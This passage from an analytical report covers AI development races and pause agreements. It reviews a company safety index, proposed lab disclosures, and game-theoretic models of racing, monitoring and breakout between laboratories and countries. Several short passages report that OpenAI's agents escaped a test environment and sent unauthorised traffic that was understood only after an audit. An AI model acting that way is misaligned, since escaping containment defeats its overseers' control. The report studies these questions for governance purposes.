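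The reviewers see the new conditions as backsliding, which is reasonable if a company would otherwise have paused alone. But a promise to pause if rivals do is also what one would expect from a party in a dilemma like the one between A and B. A panel that grades companies one at a time can't easily tell an honest offer from an excuse. The institute notes that the companies have called for a joint pause without specifying what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. Companies that answered those questions would give better evidence that their offers are serious.

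The grades are based mostly on public documents. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute says it can't verify what companies report about themselves. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered that survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so a careful company could still lose marks on both.

All these assessments go out of date quickly. The index covers evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and before the September statements. METR and SaferAI both assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

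### What each laboratory could publish

Better grading can't make up for evidence that companies withhold. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes disclosures that any laboratory could make without waiting for its rivals. Each laboratory would publicly state who inside the company can stop a model and who is accountable for going ahead, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

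An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The number of stops is ambiguous because frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on.

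For the third question, each laboratory would publish two numbers for every new generation of its systems:

- *time to build*, from the start of training until the system is ready for release;
- *time to check*, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand.

Suppose a system takes three months to build and four months to check, and the laboratory starts building the next one as soon as the first is ready. The second system will be ready a month before the review of the first is finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that accumulate in this way "review debt". They propose that each laboratory state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

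The two numbers compare the speed of checking with the speed of building inside one company, much as L and d do for agreement and progress. They don't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality, so there is no particular ratio at which a company loses control. But checking can fall behind, as it did with OpenAI's escaped agents. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

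The main weakness is that, at first, the laboratories would measure both building time and checking time themselves. A company could make its building time look longer by counting early experiments, or shorten its checking time by choosing an easy review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to take over the timing. That would require a contract or a law, which takes longer to arrange than publishing a number.

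### Time to agreement

Measuring time to agreement requires a start date and an end date, and both can be hard to choose. In 2026, for example, AI company employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. The heads of leading companies endorsed a slower pace on September 12, 46 days later. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI on September 25, 59 days after the letter.

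This looks fast. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of tasks AI can handle would have grown by about 28% in 46 days and 37% in 59 days. The other three measures are less encouraging.

| | Company heads' endorsements | US–China agreement to talk |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the letter | 46 days | 59 days |
| Reach | four leading American developers, no Chinese ones | the two governments with the leading developers |
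| Depth | declaration | declaration |
| Compliance | no shared limit to comply with | no shared limit to comply with |

The endorsements were loose, even for declarations. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but said the details still had to be worked out. Anthropic and OpenAI made a specific promise to give evaluators access, but it doesn't limit how fast either company develops AI.

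Neither event put a joint rule into force, so neither 46 nor 59 is a value of L. On December 5, 130 days after the letter, there was still no joint limit on the pace of development. At the same doubling time, 130 days is one full doubling.

The start date matters just as much. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The time from that letter to the company heads' endorsement of a slower pace was about three and a half years. The shorter figure is right for the response to one particular letter, but the longer one is a better measure of how long it took to persuade them of the idea.

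A list of successful treaties makes agreement look faster than it usually is, because it leaves out unfinished negotiations. Suppose that one of three proposals became a rule after 6 months, another after 12, and the third is still under discussion after 36. The two finished cases average 9 months, but all three would average 18 months even if the third were agreed today, and longer if talks continue.

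## Why competing developers race, and when they would slow down

How quickly developers can agree to slow down depends partly on whether they want to. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, each party either races or holds back. Real developers choose how fast to go and how much risk to accept, and they watch one another as they decide. Four formal models, published between 2013 and November 2026, add these details one at a time. They can't predict what a particular company will do, but they show what makes racing worthwhile, and therefore what an agreement would have to change.

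### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so each added unit of safety slows the team by one unit. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

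Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

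s = μ/(en), or full safety if this is more than 1.

More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because differences in capability then matter more than what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The table shows the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 60% |
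| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because anything higher would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake. Public knowledge therefore adds danger because close races happen more often than races in which everyone is weak. Halving enmity lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%.

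Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If μ = 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

The model makes three assumptions that are doubtful for AI: each team chooses once, the team with the best score always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

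### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model of two states, state i wins with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 10 and 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

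Risk usually rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners is pointless if it barely changes who wins. In the main simulation, public knowledge of states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and more dangerous above that. When m is low, public knowledge mostly leads states that are far apart in capability to compete less hard, but when m is high, it mainly leads states that are close in capability to drop their precautions.

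Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately concluded that America was far behind. The United States built quickly, and in 1961 learned it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik was a public demonstration in a close race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show the mechanism is plausible but don't test it, because the researchers picked one case to fit each combination of gap and information. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that a state well behind may hold off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable.

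Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when the parties expect rapid, predictable progress. They warned against hype that might make a race look more decisive than it is. They gave excitement about language models as an example, because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is much less convincing now, and m is probably higher than it was in 2023.

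They also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where every frontier developer trains and tests dangerous systems. States take even less care in these races because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

A developer that holds back can speed up again if a rival pulls ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can each change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1 if time is measured in years.

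A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold.

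Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but the gain is larger. If both advance together, both profits grow.

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, the discount rate is r, and both firms start level with safety at capability 0. There are two simple things they could do together:

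- *Joint pacing.* Both move at speed g and stay on the threshold, so there is no risk. Each earns e^(g(α−β)t) at time t, and the discounted total is 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- *Joint racing.* Both move at speed 1. Each earns e^((α−β)t) if there has been no disaster, which has probability e^(−λt). The discounted total is 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing pays at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

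r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, and λ is the annual hazard that racing poses to the whole business. The discount rate r cancels out. With α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.1. Profits grow 20% a year if the firms race and 10% if they pace, so racing is worth more only if λ is below 10% a year. If r = 0.3, pacing is worth 5 times current annual profit, while racing is worth 6.7 times at λ = 0.05 and 4 times at λ = 0.15.

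This comparison shows what the firms would choose together. A single firm facing a rival that always races has a higher cutoff for slowing down. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead of the rival and level with safety. Slowing to speed g keeps the frontier safe until the rival catches up, but the firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress costs the firm the same either way, so β drops out. Slowing down temporarily is therefore worthwhile if λ > (1 − g)α.

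The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The last column uses α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | Which patterns can last | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | λ below 0.10 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | λ from 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | λ above 0.25 |

In the lowest region, the firms would choose to race even if they could sign a binding contract, so they face no dilemma. Racing may still be terrible for everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

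In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of current profit by racing at once. It gets 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing. The situation resembles the revised payoffs of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, where each side mainly needs assurance about the other. A threat can provide some of that assurance. If both firms are pacing, and each would race forever once the other stopped, neither gains by stopping.

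Delay also weakens the firms' interest in an agreement, an effect missed by counting doublings during negotiations. Suppose λ = 0.15 and the firms are tied, but have already passed the safety threshold. They can return to safety only by pausing until the threshold catches up, and meanwhile the risk continues and their profits stop growing. With r = 0.3 and the other numbers above, the pause is worthwhile only if it would last about a year or less. The firms reach that limit after racing for about a year past the threshold. Beyond that point, racing forever is worth more to both of them than pausing, so a later agreement would need to offer them something besides their own future profits.

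### Why faster safety research may not end the race

When the hazard is constant, rapid safety progress nearly removes the reason to race. At g = 0.95, the two cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.025, so even a small hazard makes pacing worthwhile.

The result is different if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above safety. Racing firms then pull away from safety at speed 1 − g, so when g is close to 1 they face little danger for a long time. As g approaches 1, the extra growth from racing and the extra danger both shrink in proportion to 1 − g, so neither comes to dominate. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3, racing can still persist in this limit if each unit of distance adds no more than 0.05 to the hazard. Faster safety research never makes racing more likely in the model, but firms that expect each other to race may keep racing however fast that research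 gets.

Both versions assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common argument for racing, which is that slowing AI could slow safety research too, because alignment researchers may need more capable systems to study and to use as assistants. If so, g would fall whenever the firms slowed down, and pacing would be worth less than the formula implies. The model also has only two firms, no development costs, and a safety threshold that everyone can see. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since developers disagree about how dangerous today's systems are.

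### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when a model stays secret for a fixed period before release. A firm can then break a pacing arrangement and race without its rival noticing until that period ends. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the period, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

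With the same numbers, including r = 0.3, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 22 months if λ = 0.15, but only about 8 months if λ = 0.12. At λ = 0.10, it can't survive any lag. Above the higher cutoff, λ = 0.25, it survives any lag, because a firm does worse by racing even when nobody is watching. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. The lag is a practical concern because Anthropic has disclosed internal models stronger than its released ones.

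This conclusion appears to contradict the result that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so it can use what it learns about rivals only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use that information to detect cheating and respond. Transparency should therefore help developers that have an arrangement to protect, but may do harm in a close race without one.

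The hidden-progress model assumes that a secret AI system creates no danger until its release. This is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Danger from unreleased systems would make secret racing worse for everyone, though probably also a little less tempting.

### How much the prize for leading speeds up the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing and coordinated development might differ. In its model, several laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize.

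Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly hazards along the way, from one more month of delay. If all N laboratories follow a common rule, they lose only the monthly discount rate r from a month's delay, because they arrive together and one of them still gets the prize. They should accept the delay if V ≥ r.

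A laboratory deciding alone has less reason to wait. It counts only its share, V/N, of the reduction in hazard. It loses r, and also loses κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning get worse. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves those odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Multiplying through by N, the laboratory accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three laboratories, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.0825. Each laboratory demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the three would demand together. These are the results:

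| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but the prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Cutting research almost to zero makes the period only about four times as long, because in the model, compute is assumed to double every six months. Halving research's share of compute, from 50% to 25%, adds four months. A limit on that share would have to be very strict to add much time, and even the best one-year delay leaves a 47% risk.

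The first row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The model's result is the difference between that row and the others. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but that is a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

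The prize accounts for much of the gap, but its exact share depends on which of the two causes is removed first. The causes multiply each other, so there is no single correct split. Removing the prize's dependence on speed first closes 91% of the gap. If each laboratory first counts all the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and then removing the prize's dependence on speed closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% when racing carries a 25% risk.

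In Gan's model, adding competitors raises the risk of catastrophe, as it usually does in the 2013 model. Two laboratories would spend 11% of their compute on research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. But Gan gives each new laboratory its own compute, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if an existing company split in two.

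One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. That conclusion depends on the assumption that each laboratory chooses its research share once and can't change it later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and retaliate, and a pledge can last without a regulator if the hazard is high enough and firms detect cheating soon enough.

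Devoting more compute to safety doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%. All these results depend on safety knowledge continuing to grow while capabilities advance slowly. If it didn't grow at all, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither the racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow research.

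The most surprising result is that open source would slow the race as much as a treaty on research shares. If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, they would all share one frontier, and none could win the prize by moving faster. Each laboratory's research would add to the danger they all share and bring that laboratory no private gain. Each would therefore accept a month's delay whenever V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule.

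Current open-weight releases are far from this ideal. A developer can publish weights while keeping its training methods secret, or delay the release until it has a better system. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would benefit from published findings. The catastrophe it considers is a loss of control over AI, so it omits the danger that someone would use published findings to build a weapon. Even among the three laboratories, each could get ahead by keeping its best discovery secret. Complete openness would therefore need its own agreement and a way to detect withheld research.

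## How long a pause agreement can hold while computing power grows

Gan's common rule for three laboratories leaves out foreign competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) estimates that if the laboratories followed the rule and put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, a foreign rival that began six months behind would overtake them in about 13.6 months. In this paper, Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower. This model and the three-laboratory model cover the same stretch of AI development, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan asks how long the leader can pause alone during this period, and how long the two countries can pause together.

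### When the leader stops alone

The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through *diffusion*, the passing of methods and knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining capability gap G, so the follower's total speed is a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then t months later it is

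G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, which is how long the leader can stand still before the follower draws level:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose that each country advances by 1 unit a month and the follower is 6 units, or six months, behind. The follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then δ = 0.8/6 = 0.133 and u = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so once the leader halts, the follower catches up in T = ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. It would need only six months at a constant 1 unit a month, but it slows down because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Six months after the halt, it is still 1.9 units behind and its speed has fallen to 0.45 units a month.

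Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The paper puts America's lead over China at four to eight months and gives a guess of about a year for China to catch up if the United States halted. That lead is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

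The 12-month catch-up time is harder to check, because no leader has ever halted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a lone American pause might gain only around six months. If the follower starts six months behind, catching up in 12 months implies that diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress, while catching up in six implies that diffusion supplies none. The truth is probably in between, since Chinese companies learn a lot by training on the outputs of American models.

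A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead only if its research advances at least as fast as the follower's own. In Gan's full model, where compute keeps growing, this takes about 0.86% of the leader's compute, so the laboratories' common rule would have to be looser. The best fixed share of compute that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% chance of a global catastrophe, compared with 80% if both countries race. Some domestic rules are worse than racing, such as a cap on monthly risk, which raises the chance to 97% because it slows the leader late in the period, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

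The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving diffusion, for example through better security, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity instead, as chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.3 months.

### When both countries stop

If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same. They can then pause for longer than the leading country could alone, and most of the benefit comes from that extra time.

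| Arrangement | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the second country's programme also runs to completion, the risk is still 79% with a 24-month mutual pause.

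A mutual pause also gives each country a chance at *breakout*, a secret advance while the other holds back. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. The leader's frontier stays frozen during the pause, but a follower that breaks out later has more chips to catch up with. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower breaks out at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it does so after a year, and 5.74 months after two. This time falls by only about half in two years, although research speed quadruples, because diffusion doesn't depend on compute.

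An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow later, even if it still detects violations just as quickly. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover that the follower has broken out. That is soon enough if the follower breaks out at the start of the pause, but if it breaks out a year later, it will have overtaken the leader before inspectors find out.

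The AI Futures Project has a related worry that compute that countries don't use for capability research could pile up like "dry tinder" and cause a very fast advance once an agreement ended.

### Enough monitoring, at a price both will pay

Whether the agreement holds depends on what each country could gain by breaking it. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The countries split control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first.

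| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between A and B, and monitoring is the way out. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a breakout, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which the other country can still respond before it loses its position. The chance of exposing a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, since racing (1.0) is better for it than waiting (0.6), and the cheat also ends up with 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

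e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. So m must be at least 0.383/w, and a shorter window requires more monitoring.

Both countries will also join only if monitoring lowers their payoffs by no more than they gain from cooperating. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept more than m = 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

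Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time, which sets the window for its breakout, falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
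| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that both countries would do better by racing.

Deterrence here requires only a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of timely exposure would need m = 0.19 even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

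A pause could last longer than 18.9 months, however, because a follower that broke out at that point would need another 6.89 months to catch up. If the pause were due to end by month 25.8, the leader would restart before the follower caught up. By this arithmetic, a two-year pause could hold throughout, while the three-year pause in Gan's example would lose its support during the second year. This is a rough guide, because Gan's payoffs don't cover a follower that narrows the gap without closing it.

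### What would make the agreement last longer

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

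Halving the cost of monitoring halves the window needed, to 3.45 months. From month 31.8, the rest of the three-year pause is too short for a breakout to succeed, so cheaper monitoring would be enough for the whole pause. Inspection technology developed before the talks could therefore matter more than almost anything the negotiators write.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verified this, the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs. This raises the value of mutual restraint to 2.6, making cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the window needed falls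 to 5.44 months. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

### Rivals that are closer together

The follower in the main example is weak. Its own research achieves what 1.7% of the leader's compute would, and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. A follower that is also six months behind but does more of its own research catches up faster. When diffusion supplies only 41% of its progress, the catch-up time starts at 7.6 months, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.5.

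With no diffusion, the follower needs six months to catch up, less than the required 6.89, so the agreement can't begin. The six-month estimate from Scher and colleagues would imply this if the rest of Gan's example were right. Halving the monitoring cost would reduce the required window to 3.45 months, which is short enough even when the follower has as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months.

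If the countries are exactly level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. In Gan's analysis, how long an agreement can hold also depends on how large a head start is needed to decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18 months, until month 22.8.

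A pause agreement can't hold as long when the developers have unequal prospects. If the leader expects 55% of strategic control after a race, rather than half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement can hold only until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it can hold only until month 2.9. A leader confident of winning may therefore need to offer the follower something extra to make a pause last.

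### Slower compute growth

For countries that are level in both capability and compute, Gan derives a formula for the window d months into the pause:

w(d) = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

Here γ is the growth rate of research capacity and Δ is the decisive head start in months. The agreement can hold until the window, w(d), falls to 6.89 months. With Δ = 12, that happens in month 12.4 if compute doubles every six months, month 17.1 if it doubles every nine months (the pace *Epoch AI* reports for quarterly chip sales), and month 21.9 if it doubles every twelve months. If compute stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months and the agreement would not reach this limit.

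A pause that also limited new chips would therefore last longer, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips might let a country abandon the pause and advance its AI too quickly for others to stop it. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would lose the use of today's AI.

Better algorithms could also shorten the time a pause can hold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Gan's pause stops capability research in both countries, but suppose this progress continued in universities and small companies. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, so the two trends together would be equivalent to twelvefold growth in compute, or a doubling roughly every 3.3 months. That is close to the case in which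 Gan's agreement fails in month 10.9. Scher and colleagues would reluctantly ban such research for this reason.

### How far to trust the dates

The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any particular date. It follows from assuming that compute grows while capabilities stand still, and it appears in every variation that begins with some time to respond. The dates also depend on the payoffs, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control.

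How long the agreement can hold depends heavily on the risks assumed in the payoffs. They assume a 40% chance of catastrophe for a race and 10% for a mutual pause, while Gan's simulation gives 80% for a race and 2.3% for a three-year mutual pause. With the simulation's figures, a leader that discovered the follower breaking out would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower would know this, so at first no amount of monitoring could deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the leader's threat to restart it believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

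Gan also assumes a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, although the leader's compute grows too. If that time shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement fails in month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

In Gan's model, adequate monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each country will still race if it expects the other to, so the model doesn't show that countries would choose to cooperate. A high enough risk rules out racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But in Gan's, a very high risk can undermine the agreement, because the prospect of strategic control still tempts a country to break out of it when it expects no response.

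Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, treating the contest as lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. Yet in the simulation, if the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. How soon the follower could overtake therefore matters if a country could use a brief lead to do lasting damage, for example by attacking its rival's data centres. If only finishing first counts, the breakout wouldn't be decisive.

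Gan considers each review date separately, but countries that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 might abandon it earlier. The prospect of renewal could also encourage them to comply. The model leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race by mistake.

Because the date is so uncertain, negotiators might do better to fix the response time and let the other terms change. Gan suggests detection standards that tighten during the pause, or an earlier scheduled restart. The essay *AI breakout time*, written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, proposes keeping everyone at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities. The old Iran nuclear deal similarly aimed to keep Iran a year away from a bomb. The essay's margin is large because an estimated three years might turn out to be one. If algorithms improved, the authority running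 the pause would lower the permitted level of capability or the number of chips each party could hold.

According to the essay, AI may be only one or two years from improving itself without human help, so this plan could require destroying the weights of the strongest existing models. That might gain little time, because anyone breaking the agreement could start from the best open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that these have trailed closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026. Most of the extra time would have to come from strict limits on chips.

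## What has to be built to check an agreement, and how long that takes

Gan's model of a pause represents monitoring as a single number, how often it would expose a breakout. What real inspectors would have to look for depends on the rule. Some rules would only require them to count chips and check whether any are training models, while others would require them to judge the purpose of an experiment.

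### What each rule requires inspectors to know

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for pacing a frontier laboratory. The laboratory divides its compute among serving customers (inference), capability research and safety research. The example values in the table come from the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What the laboratory must do | What inspectors must check |
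|---|---|---|
| Pause, inference only | Use all compute to serve customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Pause with safety research | Move compute from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the rest really is safety research |
| Compute floors | Give at least 70% of compute to customers and 25% to published safety research | How the laboratory classifies its compute, and what it publishes |
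| Safety floor | Move some compute from customers to safety research | The same |
| Lag on research models | Use only the model it had nine months earlier for capability research | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

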